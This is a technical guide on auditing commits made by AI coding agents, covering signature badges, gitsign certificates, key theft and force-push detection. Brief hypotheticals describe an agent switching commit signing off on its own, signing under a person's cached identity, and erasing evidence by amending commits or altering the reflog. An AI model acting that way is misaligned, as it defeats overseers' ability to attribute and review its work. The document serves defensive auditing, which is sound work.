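GitHub automatically signs commits made on its website, so a page full of "Verified" badges may contain hardly any signatures made by people. Sharma and Kancherla examined 869,437 commits in 60 popular repositories and found that GitHub had verified 33.27% of them. The share fell to 9.65% when they excluded commits made by bots or on GitHub's website. The Redis database's repository had 2,784 commits with valid signatures, but only one after the same exclusions.

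Mockus found the same pattern on a larger scale. About 17.59% of the commits in the collection had a signature, but two platform keys accounted for 95.9% of the links between keys and authors. Only 0.74% of the 62.6 million authors had signed with a personal key. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since Mockus had not yet linked SSH keys to authors. Even so, for most people named in public repositories, an auditor has no personal signature to compare with a suspicious commit.

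### When a key expires or someone steals it

Commits outlast the keys that signed them, because developers replace their keys, leave the company or lose their laptops. GitHub (2022) began to keep the verified badge on earlier commits after a GPG key expired, or after its owner revoked it for a reason other than compromise. Until late 2024, though, GitHub checked signatures on demand, so a service outage or a change of key could turn a verified commit into an unverified one, according to GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024).

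When someone pushes a signed commit, GitHub now checks the signature and stores the result permanently. Its current documentation says that a verified commit stays verified even if the key later expires or its owner revokes it, and that GitHub will not check the signature again. The documentation makes no exception for compromised keys.

Suppose someone steals the agent's signing key and push credentials on 3 August, and the team revokes the key on 20 August. Revoking the key stops further misuse, but commits the thief has already pushed keep their badges, as do the agent's genuine commits. The team therefore has to list and review everything the key signed from 3 August onwards.

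The stored result includes the time of the check, which is useful because it comes from GitHub. The signer's computer supplies the dates in the commit, and Courtès points out that the dates in GPG signatures are also easy to forge. For older commits, however, the stored time could be years later than the push. If someone pushed a commit before GitHub introduced these records, GitHub creates one the next time it verifies the signature, for instance when someone views the badge.

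Checking a signature with Git on the auditor's own computer can give a different result from GitHub's badge, because the badge records a past decision and the local check uses the auditor's current list of trusted keys. If the auditor puts a stolen SSH key on Git's revocation list, every signature by that key becomes invalid, including those made before the theft. The auditor can instead give a key an end date in the allowed-signers file, which keeps its earlier signatures valid. This suits a routine key change but is risky after a theft, because the thief can backdate new commits.

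### The Guix objection

Courtès works on GNU Guix, a tool that installs software using package definitions kept in a Git repository. Users fetch updates directly from that repository, so a bad commit can soon reach their computers. Courtès argues that the "Verified" labels on GitHub and GitLab offer very limited protection and may give people a false sense of security.

Verifying which person signed a commit depends on the platform, because the link between a key and a person is in the platform's account database. Someone with only a copy of the repository can't reproduce the check. The platform also signs commits made on its website, so every project it hosts has to trust it. GitHub publishes the public key for these signatures, which lets anyone verify them offline, but this shows only that GitHub signed the commit. The auditor still has to rely on GitHub to identify who requested it.

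A verified badge can show that a key on some account signed a commit, but not that the project had authorised the key's owner to make the change, so a stranger's commit can be verified too.

Guix deals with both problems by keeping a file of authorised keys in the repository. Its tool accepts a commit only if the signing key is listed in that file in each of the commit's parents. In the web shop, if the file in commit A lists only Maya's key, the tool would reject commit B if the agent signed it, even with a valid signature. If Maya first made a commit that added the agent's key, the tool would accept the agent's later commits until someone removed the key. The tool checks the file in the parents so that a commit can't authorise itself. Because the file is in the repository, an auditor can also see, years later and offline, which keys the project accepted at each point.

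The user still has to learn from a reliable source which commit to start from. The method has worked well in practice. By 2022 it had covered more than 32,000 commits, with one incident in almost two years, when a developer mistakenly signed a commit with an unauthorised key. Everyone who tried to update saw an error, and the developers removed the commit within minutes.

But the method has some drawbacks for agents. Any key on the list can be used to sign changes to any file, so a team can't use the method to limit an agent to editing `service.yaml`. It also works poorly with pull requests. If the agent's key isn't on the list, Maya can't accept its branch by clicking a button on the forge. She has to sign the commits again on her own computer, which replaces them with new ones.

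Developers of Nix, a similar tool, rejected a proposal to require signed commits partly because they wanted to keep merging on GitHub's website. They also already regarded GitHub as a trusted third party. This is the best argument for the badge, because a team that lets GitHub decide who may push and deploys whatever is on `main` already depends on GitHub's honesty. Checking badges takes little effort and adds some protection against impersonation.

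Commit signatures do protect against impersonation. Ginesin cites an analysis of an attack on trivy-action, a component that runs security scans on GitHub, in which signature validity distinguished the malicious commits from the originals they had replaced. Since 22 June 2026, Grafana, which makes monitoring software, has required verified signatures in all its repositories. Grafana's *Action Required* gives protection against impersonation as one reason and verifying that commits come from the person who authored them as another. A signature cannot establish the latter when an agent can use that person's key.

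For everyday work on GitHub, the badge is probably enough to catch a stranger using a colleague's name. The Guix objection is much stronger when a company needs to check its history without GitHub, for example after moving to another forge, or to prove that an agent had permission when it made a commit. The badge can't help with either, so the company should keep its own dated list of authorised keys.

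### How Copilot came to sign its commits

When GitHub released the Copilot coding agent, now called the cloud agent, the agent's commits were unsigned, although GitHub already signed commits by its other bots. Hutchings, a product director at GitHub, had announced that signing was on by default for all bots, including Dependabot, which proposes updates to outdated libraries.

The June 2025 blog post *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* demonstrates that someone else could make a commit under Copilot's name and have the pull request show it as Copilot's work. The post's fake commit had no "Verified" badge, but neither did Copilot's real commits, so a reader could not have used the badge to tell them apart.

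The author's organisation required signed commits and had to switch the requirement off to merge the agent's work. The post defends the decision on the grounds that the team had code reviews, automated security tests and a well-protected build process, and that signing was its least important security measure. That may have been a reasonable judgement about harmful code, which signatures don't detect. But the decision was a poor one for attribution, because the team also stopped requiring signatures from people to admit one agent.

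GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) confirms that the agent could not sign commits, and that GitHub automatically disabled it in repositories with rules it couldn't follow. In November 2025, GitHub began letting administrators exempt Copilot from the signing rule while keeping the rule for everyone else, but the agent's own commits remained unsigned.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent began signing every commit in April 2026. *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* says that the badge on these commits gives confidence that the agent made them and that nobody has tampered with them. GitHub runs both the agent and the forge, so it is vouching for its own product, but an impostor without access to its systems can't easily produce the same signature. The signature covers the commit message, so it also protects the trailers that name the person who set the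 task and link to the session log. A commit attributed to Copilot is now suspect if it dates from after the change and has no badge. Earlier commits remain unsigned, and signing them would change their hashes.

Other companies' agents have the same problem. In *Add GPG signing support for Vercel Agent code review commits*, a request from April 2026, a team explains that its signing rule blocks the commits Vercel's agent makes when an engineer accepts a suggestion. The team's engineers have to copy the suggestions by hand and commit them locally. An engineer's valid signature can then satisfy the rule, but unless someone adds a label, nothing in the commit shows that an agent wrote the change.

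## Signing without stored keys: Sigstore gitsign

An agent that signs with an ordinary key needs a copy of it stored somewhere, and anyone who steals that copy can sign as the agent until the team notices. Gitsign, a tool from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, avoids this by making a new key, using it for at most ten minutes and then discarding it. People call this keyless signing, although Lynch admits in *Keyless Git commit signing with Gitsign and GitHub Actions* that it does use keys. The keys don't last long enough to identify anyone, so a certificate has to connect each one to a person or program.

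### From a login to a signed commit

Gitsign relies on three services. An identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, confirms who is asking to sign. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues the certificates. Rekor is a transparency log, an append-only log whose past entries nobody can alter without detection. When an agent makes commit B, the sequence is:

1. Gitsign gets a token from the identity provider. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm to another who a user or program is. It is a signed statement of who is asking, which service the token is for and when it expires.
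2. Gitsign creates a temporary private key and the matching public key.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, which checks the token and issues a certificate valid for ten minutes.
4. Gitsign signs the commit's payload and puts the signature and the certificate in the commit.
5. It records the signing in Rekor.

In the notation used for ordinary signatures:

```
token       = Sign(provider's key, identity + intended service + expiry)
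certificate = Sign(Fulcio's key, public key + identity + issuer + validity period)
signature   = Sign(temporary private key, payload of B)
log entry   = hash of hash(B) + certificate + time of entry
```

The issuer in the certificate is the identity provider that signed the token. The log entry contains only a hash of the commit's hash, so it doesn't reveal the code.

### Why the signature outlasts the certificate

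An auditor may check commit B two years after its certificate expired. The certificate only needs to have been valid when the agent signed, and Rekor provides evidence of that by adding its own time to each entry. The program's README, Sigstore's *Gitsign*, prints a real signature from 13 January 2023 with these times:

| Event | Time (GMT) |
|---|---|
| The certificate becomes valid | 21:00:13 |
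| Rekor records the signing | 21:00:13 |
| The certificate expires | 21:10:13 |

Rekor's time falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period, so the signature still counts as valid today. If someone had recovered the private key the next morning, they could have signed another commit with their computer's clock set back, but Rekor would have dated the entry 14 January and verification would have failed. GPG alone doesn't offer this protection, because its dates are easy to forge.

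The auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the log. Rekor combines the hashes of its entries in a tree whose top hash depends on every entry, much as a commit's hash depends on the history before it. The sample signature includes 13 hashes, enough to connect its entry to the top hash of a log with 6,954,358 entries. If the operator altered an old entry, the top hash would no longer match copies that other people had saved, but the auditor still has to trust Rekor's clock.

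### An agent in a CI job

Continuous integration (CI) services run tests and other tasks automatically, for example when someone pushes to a repository. Some can give each job an OIDC token that identifies the job. This is a workload identity, which belongs to a running program instead of a person. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a job needs the `id-token: write` permission to get the token. Lynch explains that gitsign then finds the token automatically, so nobody has to store a signing key in the CI system.

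Suppose the web shop's repository is `shop/config` and the agent runs from a workflow file, `agent.yml`, which lists the job's steps. Sigstore publishes a directory of certificate fields, and under its rules B's certificate would include:

| Field | Value for commit B |
|---|---|
| Subject | `shop/config/.github/workflows/agent.yml@refs/heads/main` |
| Issuer | GitHub Actions' token service |
| Source repository digest | hash(A) |
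| Build trigger | `workflow_dispatch` (someone started the run by hand) |
| Run invocation | `shop/config/actions/runs/8127/attempts/1` |
| Runner environment | `github-hosted` |

The real subject, issuer and run fields contain full web addresses. The run field is the most useful to an investigator, who can follow it from B to the run on GitHub and read its output, if GitHub still has it. The digest is easy to misread because it contains the hash of A, the commit the job started from. B didn't exist when the job began.

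The certificate has no field for the person who started the run, the agent's model or its instructions. It shows that the job came from `agent.yml`, but not that an agent was involved. If two agents run from the same file, or an agent and an ordinary script commit from the same job, their certificates have the same subject. A team can avoid this by giving each agent its own workflow file and letting nothing else commit from it.

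Some certificates contain less. Sigstore requires CI services to identify the issuer, the build instructions and the type of machine, but it only recommends including the source commit, and the run is optional. Lynch's example from May 2022 names the repository, workflow, branch, commit and trigger, but not the run. A 2023 example from Buildkite, another CI service, identifies only the pipeline and the issuer. Healy, who works at Buildkite, shows a fuller certificate in a code change to Fulcio, with the address of a specific build and job. A team should print a certificate from its own pipeline to check which of these fields it contains before relying on them.

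To verify B, an auditor states which identity and issuer the certificate must have:

```
gitsign verify \
  --certificate-identity=(address of agent.yml on main) \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer=(address of GitHub Actions' token service) \
  (hash of B)
```

The command checks that the signature matches the commit, that Rekor has an entry for it, and that the certificate contains the required identity and issuer. In Buildkite's example, the last check fails with an error because the required identity is a particular pipeline, but the certificate names `joe@example.com` with Google as issuer.

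The auditor has to specify the issuer because an identity is only as reliable as the service that confirmed it. An email address confirmed by the company's own login system may deserve more trust than the same address confirmed elsewhere.

The branch name at the end of the subject also matters. If the agent edits `agent.yml` on a branch called `test` and runs the edited version, the certificate's subject ends in `test`. A check for the exact subject on `main` rejects the resulting commit, but a looser check for any subject containing `agent.yml` accepts it.

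Git's own command, `git verify-commit`, is a poor substitute because it cannot pass an expected identity to gitsign, so it checks only the signature and the log entry. Anyone with a Google account can get a certificate from the public Fulcio service, so a stranger's commit would pass. Gitsign prints a warning in this case, but an automated script could easily ignore it. Sigstore's *Gitsign*, the quick-start guide on the project's website, still demonstrates `git verify-commit`, so a team that has copied its commands should replace that one.

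Even the stricter command doesn't compare the certificate with the names in the commit. Gitsign's `matchCommitter` setting requires the committer to match the certificate, but it is off by default. Commit B could name Maya as author and committer while its certificate names the agent's workflow. An auditor should treat the certificate as the better evidence.

### An agent on Maya's laptop

If the agent runs in Maya's terminal instead, gitsign has no CI token, so it opens her browser. She signs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Fulcio issues a certificate with her email address. The commit has a valid signature and a public log entry that both name Maya, even though the agent made the change.

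She may hardly notice if she has chosen a provider in gitsign's settings and is already signed in, because the browser then usually goes straight to a success page, which gitsign closes after six seconds by default. Gitsign also has an optional cache that keeps the key and certificate in memory until the certificate expires. With the cache on, Maya could sign in to make one commit of her own, and the agent could then sign others in her name for up to ten minutes without opening the browser again.

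This is the same problem as the unlocked GPG key, but with a shorter time limit. Gitsign improves attribution only when the agent has its own identity, and one way to provide that is to run the agent in a CI job. Gitsign also accepts tokens from Google's cloud and from SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs on servers, so an agent on a company server can have its own identity too.

### Compared with GPG and SSH keys

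| | GPG or SSH key | Gitsign |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief can sign until the team notices | A stolen temporary key is useful for ten minutes at most |
| Rotation | Someone has to replace the key and distribute the new public key | Automatic, because gitsign makes new keys all the time |
| Revocation | GPG keys can carry an expiry or revocation; SSH users need a separate list | The team blocks the identity, since the key has usually expired already |
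| Offline use | Signing and verifying work without a network | Signing needs the identity provider, Fulcio and Rekor; by default verifying needs Rekor |
| Privacy | Signing sends nothing to a public log | The public log contains email addresses or repository and workflow names |

Gitsign's protection against theft covers only the temporary key. Someone who takes over Maya's Google account can keep getting certificates in her name until she recovers it. The team now has to protect a login instead of a key file. Most companies are probably better at protecting logins, because they already manage them for employees and close them when people leave.

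Revocation works differently because the identity outlasts its keys. If an intruder controls the agent's workflow from 3 to 20 August, disabling the workflow stops new signatures, but `gitsign verify` still accepts the intruder's commits because they have the right subject and issuer. The team has to exclude commits from those dates itself. Rekor makes this easier than it would be with SSH keys, because the intruder can't backdate a log entry. Commits with log entries from before 3 August can stay trusted, and the team can review the rest.

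The privacy problem is the hardest to fix later, because Rekor is append-only. Lynch warns that organisations may regard the repository and branch names in these certificates as sensitive. A company with a private repository called `shop/merger-plans` would publish that name the first time its agent signed a commit there. Anyone could also count how often the agent signs. The log has become easier to search since August 2025, when Sigstore released a copy of it as a public database. A company can keep the names private by running its own Fulcio and Rekor, but then the company under audit also controls the log.

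### What a stolen token allows

A thief who copies the agent's OIDC token can use it to get certificates in the agent's name until the token expires. A certificate issued just before then lets the thief keep signing for almost ten more minutes. Anything the thief signs before the certificate expires stays valid permanently. However, a token names the service it is for, so Fulcio should reject one that the job requested for its cloud provider. The thief also needs separate credentials to push to the forge.

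An intruder who controls the job itself is more dangerous, because they can request new tokens for as long as it runs. The permission to request tokens covers the whole job, including any third-party component it uses. A defender should check which jobs have `id-token: write` and remove it from those that don't use the tokens to sign or to log in to another service.

Unlike a stolen GPG key, a stolen token can't be used to make a verifiable signature in secret, because gitsign's check requires a log entry. Sigstore's rekor-monitor program watches the log for chosen identities. If it reports a signing by `agent.yml` when the workflow wasn't running, someone else has used the workflow's identity. A team can also hash the commit hashes in its repository and look for log entries that match none of the results. Each such entry is evidence of a signed commit that the repository no longer contains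 or never contained. Some will be harmless, since gitsign also logs commits that the agent later abandons.

### Dependence on the log

If a team sets Git to sign every commit with gitsign, each commit needs an internet connection. An agent may be unable to commit during an outage, so the team should decide in advance whether the agent waits or commits unsigned. Otherwise, the agent might switch signing off on its own.

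Verification depends on Rekor for much longer, because by default gitsign looks up the commit's entry in the log each time someone checks the commit. In offline mode, gitsign stores Rekor's confirmation in the commit itself, so it stays available even if the service changes. Sigstore's README describes this mode as experimental but says it will eventually become the default.

Recent changes to Rekor make the offline mode more attractive. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, published in October 2025, introduced a version that is cheaper to run but has no search index, and users are expected to keep the proof they receive when they sign. The new version also no longer signs the time of each entry, so users need a separate timestamp service. Gitsign has an optional setting for one.

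Sigstore originally planned to move everyone to the new version of its log, but the public service will now keep the old version as its default "for the foreseeable future". The developers have promised a year's notice before they stop accepting new entries in the old log. A year is enough time to change a pipeline, but companies often need to keep audit records for longer. An organisation that expects to check an agent's commits in 2031 should save the log entries now, or test the offline mode and use it if it works reliably.

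OSV's *CVE-2026-44309* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in gitsign itself. The content gitsign verified, the commit Git showed to the user and the hash in Rekor might not match, so an auditor could see a successful check for content other than the commit on the screen. GitLab lists the flaw as medium severity and says it affects every version before 0.16.0. Running `gitsign --version` shows whether a computer needs updating.

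### How GitHub and GitLab show these commits

GitHub labels gitsign commits "Unverified" because it checks X.509 signatures against the certificate authorities that Mozilla's browsers trust, and Sigstore isn't one of them. Adding Sigstore to the list wouldn't be enough, because an ordinary X.509 check treats an expired certificate as invalid. GitHub would also have to consult Rekor to confirm that the certificate was valid when the commit was signed.

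The label is misleading because an unsigned commit, which normally has no label, looks less suspicious than one signed with gitsign. GitHub's rule requiring signed commits also blocks commits that GitHub can't verify, so a team that uses gitsign for its agent can't apply that rule to the agent's branch and needs another way to check signatures there.

GitLab.com shows no "Verified" badge for X.509 signatures, because only customers who run their own copy of GitLab can add a certificate authority. Adding Fulcio to a self-run copy probably wouldn't help. GitLab's *Sign commits and tags with X.509 certificates* says that the certificate's email address must match a verified address in GitLab, but a CI job's certificate has no email address. GitLab also expects the certificate to include the address of a revocation list and, if the certificate restricts its uses, to permit email protection. The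 certificates that Sigstore and Buildkite publish include no such address and permit only code signing.

*Support keyless commit signing with GitSign*, an open request on GitLab's issue tracker, asks for commits to be signed automatically with a user's GitLab identity. GitLab's instructions for signing software packages with Cosign, another Sigstore tool, require GitLab.com. If the same restriction applies to commits, customers who run their own GitLab can't use the public Fulcio service to sign their agents' commits in CI. The service would be available only to pipelines on GitLab.com, the one edition that can't show the badge.

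### Enforcing an identity policy

The forges don't check these signatures usefully, so a team has to check them elsewhere. The simplest way is to run `gitsign verify` in an automated test and reject the change if verification fails. Buildkite suggests doing this in the deployment pipeline, so that only changes from a trusted source reach production. In the web shop, the pipeline could refuse to deploy B unless its certificate named `agent.yml` on `main`.

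Chainguard, a software security company, sells a tool called Guardener that checks every commit in a pull request against a policy file in the repository. A policy for the web shop might be:

```
spec:
  authorities:
    - keyless:
        url: (address of Fulcio)
        identities:
          - subject: (address of agent.yml on main)
            issuer: (address of GitHub Actions' token service)
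          - subject: maya@shop.example
            issuer: (address of Google's login service)
      ctlog:
        url: (address of Rekor)
```

Guardener accepts a commit if it satisfies any listed authority. Here it would accept commits signed by the agent's workflow or by Maya, and reject a stranger's commit even if its signature was valid. The policy can also include ordinary GPG keys.

Chainguard's example accepts any `example.com` address that Google has confirmed. This is convenient for a company with hundreds of engineers, but it also accepts commits that agents sign through those engineers' browsers. Another example adds the key GitHub uses to sign commits made on its website, which a team needs if it merges there. The team again has to trust GitHub's account checks for those commits.

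Like Guix's file of authorised keys, the policy can't limit the agent to editing `service.yaml`, and a person should have to approve any change to the policy file. Gittuf, a tool that enforces access rules independently of the forge, can also use Sigstore identities. Guardener checks commits in pull requests, so a team that relies on it also needs a branch rule that stops the agent from pushing directly to `main`.

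## Force-pushes and rewritten history

A signature check covers only the commits that are on a branch when someone runs it, so it misses any that somebody has already removed. Programmers routinely remove commits with ordinary Git commands, mostly for good reasons.

### Amending, rebasing and force-pushing

In the web shop's repository, `main` contains commits A (Maya's configuration file), B (the agent's change to 20 copies) and C (Maya's README). Maya's laptop and the forge each have a copy of the branch.

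Amending replaces the latest commit. If Maya corrects the message of C with `git commit --amend`, Git creates a new commit, C1, with the same files and parent, and moves her local `main` from C to C1. A and B keep their hashes.

Rebasing rebuilds a series of commits one after another. In its interactive form, Maya gets a list of commits and can edit, combine, reorder or drop them. If she drops B, Git applies her README directly on top of A and creates C2:

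```
hash(C)  = H(tree of C,  hash(B), author, committer, message)
hash(C2) = H(tree of C2, hash(A), author, committer, message)
```

C2 has a different parent from C and also a different tree, because `service.yaml` now has `copies: 2` again.

| What Maya does | Commits on `main` afterwards | Commits that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Amends C | A, B, C1 | C |
| Edits B in a rebase | A, B′, C′ | B, C |
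| Drops B in a rebase | A, C2 | B, C |
| Reverts B | A, B, C, D | None |

`git revert` adds a new commit, D, that undoes B's change without rewriting history, so B remains in the record. For a change that has already reached production, reverting is better for an audit because a reader can see both the mistake and the correction.

So far, only Maya's laptop has changed. If she drops B and tries to push, Git refuses because the forge's `main` is at C, and C isn't an ancestor of C2. Truffle Security's *How to scan force pushed commits for secrets* explains that this refusal stops people from accidentally erasing their colleagues' work. Maya can override it with `git push --force`, which moves the forge's `main` from C to C2. This is a force-push, a push that moves a ref on the server to a commit that doesn't descend from the previous one. The safer `--force-with-lease` moves the ref only if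 it is still where Maya's copy last recorded it. That protects her colleagues' new commits, but B still drops out of `main`.

The GitOps controller then finds `copies: 2` and shuts down eighteen web servers, although no commit on `main` describes a reduction.

### Why the new history passes every check

If someone removes commit B from the history A, B, C and replaces C with a new commit, C2, the result still passes `git fsck`, as any rewritten history does. The command checks a repository by recomputing the hashes of its stored objects, and those of A and C2 are valid. Removing B also leaves no visible gap, because a commit refers to its parents but not to its successors, and Git doesn't number commits.

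Signatures don't reveal the change either. Git discards a commit's old signature when it rewrites the commit, but if Maya's Git is set to sign commits automatically, C2 gets a new, valid signature from her key.

By default, amending or rebasing a commit keeps the original author and author date but sets the committer to whoever ran the command. If the agent amends one of Maya's commits, Git still lists Maya as the author of whatever the agent added. A committer date much later than the author date can be a sign that someone rewrote the commit, but an emailed correction that Maya committed a week later would show the same gap.

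An auditor who saved the hash of C can detect the rewrite with one command:

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor (saved hash of C) main
```

The check succeeds only if commit C is still in the history of `main`. Rapaport and colleagues used the same idea to study altered histories. They compared two snapshots of a repository and counted its history as altered if a commit in the earlier snapshot was missing from the later one.

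Like any check against a saved hash, this one misses commits pushed after the hash was saved. If the agent pushes a commit D at 10:00 and someone moves `main` back to C at 10:20, the check still passes, even though the controller may have run D in production for twenty minutes.

### Where the old commits survive

A force-push doesn't delete B and C, and an investigator who starts within a few weeks has a good chance of finding a copy.

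| Place | How long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflog on the computer where someone rewrote the branch | 30 days by default, less if someone deletes the copy | Anyone with access to that computer, including an agent that works there |
| Colleagues' clones | Until the colleague deletes or cleans up the clone | The colleague |
| The forge's stored objects | Uncertain, possibly indefinitely on GitHub | Anyone who can read the repository and knows the hash |
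| Public archives of source code | Indefinitely, if the archive copied the commit in time | Everyone |

On Maya's laptop, the reflog still lists C as an earlier position of `main`. A reflog is useful for recovering from accidents, but it is poor evidence against the agent because the agent can alter or delete the reflog in its own working copy.

A colleague's clone is more independent. When the colleague next fetches from the forge, Git prints "forced update", but their local `main` stays at C until they change it. Rapaport and colleagues point out that few people can notice a rewrite, because that requires both an old copy and a reason to update it. Automated jobs often make a fresh clone each time, so they get only the new history. The colleague can also accidentally bring B back by merging the two histories and pushing the result.

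GitHub keeps commits that are no longer on any branch, though it isn't clear for how long. The security researcher Brizinov concludes in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets* that it keeps them "from what we can tell, forever". Oasis Security's *Git, History, and Hidden Mistakes* says they remain available until GitHub's clean-up process removes them. A repository's owner can also ask GitHub support to delete them. Anyone who finds an important commit among them should therefore save a copy the same day.

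To open such a commit, an investigator needs its hash. They can look for it on the pull request's GitHub page, which lists force-pushes to the branch with the hashes before and after, though the list can be incomplete. For example, one public pull request shows that a developer force-pushed the branch "2 times, most recently from af10a7e to cfb07bd", but doesn't give the hash from before the first push.

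Public repositories have another source of hashes. GitHub publishes a feed of public events, including pushes, and an outside project called GH Archive saves the feed in hourly files. According to *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024), GitHub cut the period for which people can query the feed from 90 days to 30 in January 2025. GH Archive keeps its files, so an investigator can still find the hash from an old push there and use it to request the commit from GitHub.

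Finding B on GitHub by its hash doesn't prove that B was ever on `main`, because GitHub stores a repository's commits together with those of its forks (other users' copies) and can display a fork's commit under the original repository's address. When it does, it shows a warning that the commit belongs to no branch of the repository. The investigator therefore also needs a record that `main` once pointed to B or to one of its descendants.

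Software Heritage, the archive that Rapaport and colleagues used, keeps the files as well as the hashes, but it visits repositories irregularly. The version they used covered more than 310 million repositories and software packages, 199 million of which the archive had visited fewer than twice. It is unlikely to have a commit that was on a small project's branch for an afternoon. Neither archive has anything from a private repository like the web shop's, so the investigator has to rely on the company's own computers and the forge.

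### Good reasons to rewrite

Programmers often rewrite a branch's history before asking colleagues to review it, for example to combine a commit with a later correction or to clarify a commit message. Some teams expect each pull request to end up as a single commit, which many forges can create with a squash merge. Bots also rewrite history. Renovate, a bot that proposes updates to a project's libraries, replaces its own commits when a newer update comes out before anyone has merged the old one.

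Rewriting history shouldn't worry a programmer, but it can remove evidence an investigator needs. If the agent committed 200 copies to its own branch, saw the load test fail and then amended the commit to 20, the branch no longer shows the failed attempt. A reasonable policy is to let agents rewrite their own branches before review, keep the session log as a record of abandoned attempts, and use a branch rule to forbid force-pushes to `main`.

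The most urgent reason to rewrite history is to remove a secret, such as a password or private key, that someone committed by mistake. Rapaport and colleagues found that about 13 million alterations, across 75,000 repositories, removed files whose names suggested they held secrets. They inspected a random sample by hand and confirmed that the files contained private information, including login details and keys for production systems.

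Removing the file from the history doesn't make the secret safe, because people can still read it wherever the old commits survive. Ayrey and Leon note that GitHub's documentation warns about this. Brizinov searched GH Archive for force-pushes since 2020 that contained no new commits. Such a push often means that someone has moved a branch back to an earlier commit to get rid of a mistake. The secrets Brizinov recovered from the discarded commits earned $25,000 in bug bounties.

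The first step after a leak is therefore to revoke the secret and issue a new one. Rapaport and colleagues argue that once a team has done this, there is little point in rewriting the history as well. That is right for passwords and keys, and an auditor would welcome the intact history. But a team can't revoke customer records. If the agent had committed a file of them, the team would have to rewrite the history and ask the forge to delete its stored copies, knowing that other copies might remain. Before doing so, the team should record the old and new hashes, the reason for the rewrite and the name of the person who approved it somewhere outside the repository, because without that record the rewrite would look the same as a cover-up to a later investigator.

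Rewrites that alter licence files are harder to defend. The same study found them on the main branches of 32,169 repositories. Of the 65,688 alterations where the licence could be identified before and after the change, most were small updates, but 14% replaced the licence entirely. Users who kept no old copy could then have trouble showing that they had received the software under the earlier terms.

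### How common rewriting is

Rapaport and colleagues examined 111 million public repositories that Software Heritage had visited at least twice. They report results in several units that are easy to confuse. The table shows what each unit would count if the web shop were public and Maya replaced B with B′.

| Unit | In the web shop | In the study |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with an altered history | 1 | 1,218,547 |
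| Root-cause commits, which someone changed directly | 1 (B) | 8,720,085 |
| Alterations | 2 (B and C) | 12,542,848,352 |

The researchers use the word "alteration" inconsistently. By their formal definition, each alteration has at least one root-cause commit, so 12.5 billion alterations could not have only 8.7 million root causes. The 12.5 billion figure apparently counts every missing commit, including those that changed only because an ancestor did. That averages about 1,400 missing commits for each commit that someone changed directly.

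About 1.10% of the repositories had a history that changed between two visits by the archive. The true share must be higher, because the archive misses rewrites that someone reverses before its next visit and commits that were added and removed between visits.

Of the 12.5 billion alterations, 37.57% were on pull-request branches, 11.39% on main branches and 9.56% on Renovate's branches. Because these are shares of alterations, a single rewrite near the start of a long history can outweigh thousands of small ones. Only 1.10% of repositories had any alteration at all, so the main-branch figure doesn't mean that about one main branch in nine was rewritten, although the study's discussion calls it an "alteration rate for main branches". In repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars, main branches accounted for only 1.8% of alterations and pull requests for 56%.

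Popular repositories had altered histories more often, at 3.3% of those with 1,000 or more stars and 0.3% of those with one star or none. Busy projects have more branches and pull requests to tidy up, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that their developers are more careless.

In 1,160,725 of the root-cause commits, only the metadata changed and the files stayed the same. More than half of these (667,424) had a different author afterwards. Some people were probably correcting an email address, and the study can't establish motives, but the result shows that the author field can be changed long after the commit.

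### A much higher estimate, and why to doubt it

Mockus (2026), in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, reports a figure 23 times as high, with at least one force-push in 25.47% of 78,125,788 GitHub repositories. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since Software Heritage can easily miss a force-push to a short-lived branch, but a gap this large is still reason to examine the method.

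Mockus used GH Archive's record of pushes. Each entry gives two hashes for the branch: `before` and `head`, the commit at its tip after the push. Mockus arranged the pushes to each branch by time and counted a force-push wherever `before` differed from the previous push's `head`. The preprint illustrates this with three pushes, which in the web shop would be:

| Push | `before` in Mockus's example | `before` under GitHub's definition |
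|---|---|---|
| Maya starts the branch with A | None | None |
| The agent adds B | A | A |
| Maya force-pushes C2, which replaces B | A | B |

The third row is the problem. GitHub defines `before` as the most recent commit on the ref before the push, and *GitHubPushEventModel*, in the documentation for the Safir programming library, repeats this definition. The ref pointed to B immediately before Maya's force-push. If GitHub's definition applies, `before` would be B, which matches the previous `head`. An ordinary force-push would then leave the chain unbroken, and the method would not detect it.

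The field probably has the same meaning in the public feed that GH Archive collects, since it has the same name there. This is not certain, because the definition comes from webhooks, the notifications that GitHub sends to programs chosen by a repository's owner. Comparing the inferred force-pushes with a sample of known ones would settle the question, but Mockus reports no such test.

If force-pushes don't cause the breaks, missing records probably do. When GH Archive fails to save a push, the next push's `before` won't match the last `head` on file. Deleting a branch and later creating another with the same name could also produce a break. Mockus acknowledges that gaps in the archive can look like force-pushes, but argues that they hardly affect the count of rewritten commits because World of Code, the collection of repositories the study checked each commit against, almost always has the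 commits involved in a false break. The preprint's own results make this hard to accept, because World of Code had only 53.35% of the commits in the push records.

Mockus reports 8,689,485 repositories in which every recorded commit "was later force-pushed away". A later push can't have removed the last commit pushed to a branch, so this result presumably arises because World of Code failed to collect the latest commits, not because history was rewritten.

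The 25.47% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of repositories that have had a force-push. The same doubt applies to the preprint's claims that projects had rewritten 6.47% of all recorded commits and that this hides 10.82% of programmers' output. The 1.10% figure from Software Heritage is safer to cite, as a minimum.

Mockus also correctly states that push events in 2026 no longer list individual commits, but the change came earlier. GitHub (2025) announced that it would remove commit summaries and counts from these events on 7 October 2025. The change affected Harness, a company that sells software for measuring development work. Its support page *Commit ingestion* says it had to recover missing commits from October 2025 to 5 January 2026. Investigators can still use the hashes in an event to request the details from GitHub, but they can no longer find suspicious force-pushes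 by searching the feed for events with a commit count of zero, as Brizinov did.

A company can use GitHub's push webhook to detect force-pushes to its own repositories instead of inferring them. According to Docs.rs, which hosts documentation for software libraries, the webhook includes a `forced` field that is true if the push was a force-push.

### Moved tags and the tj-actions attack

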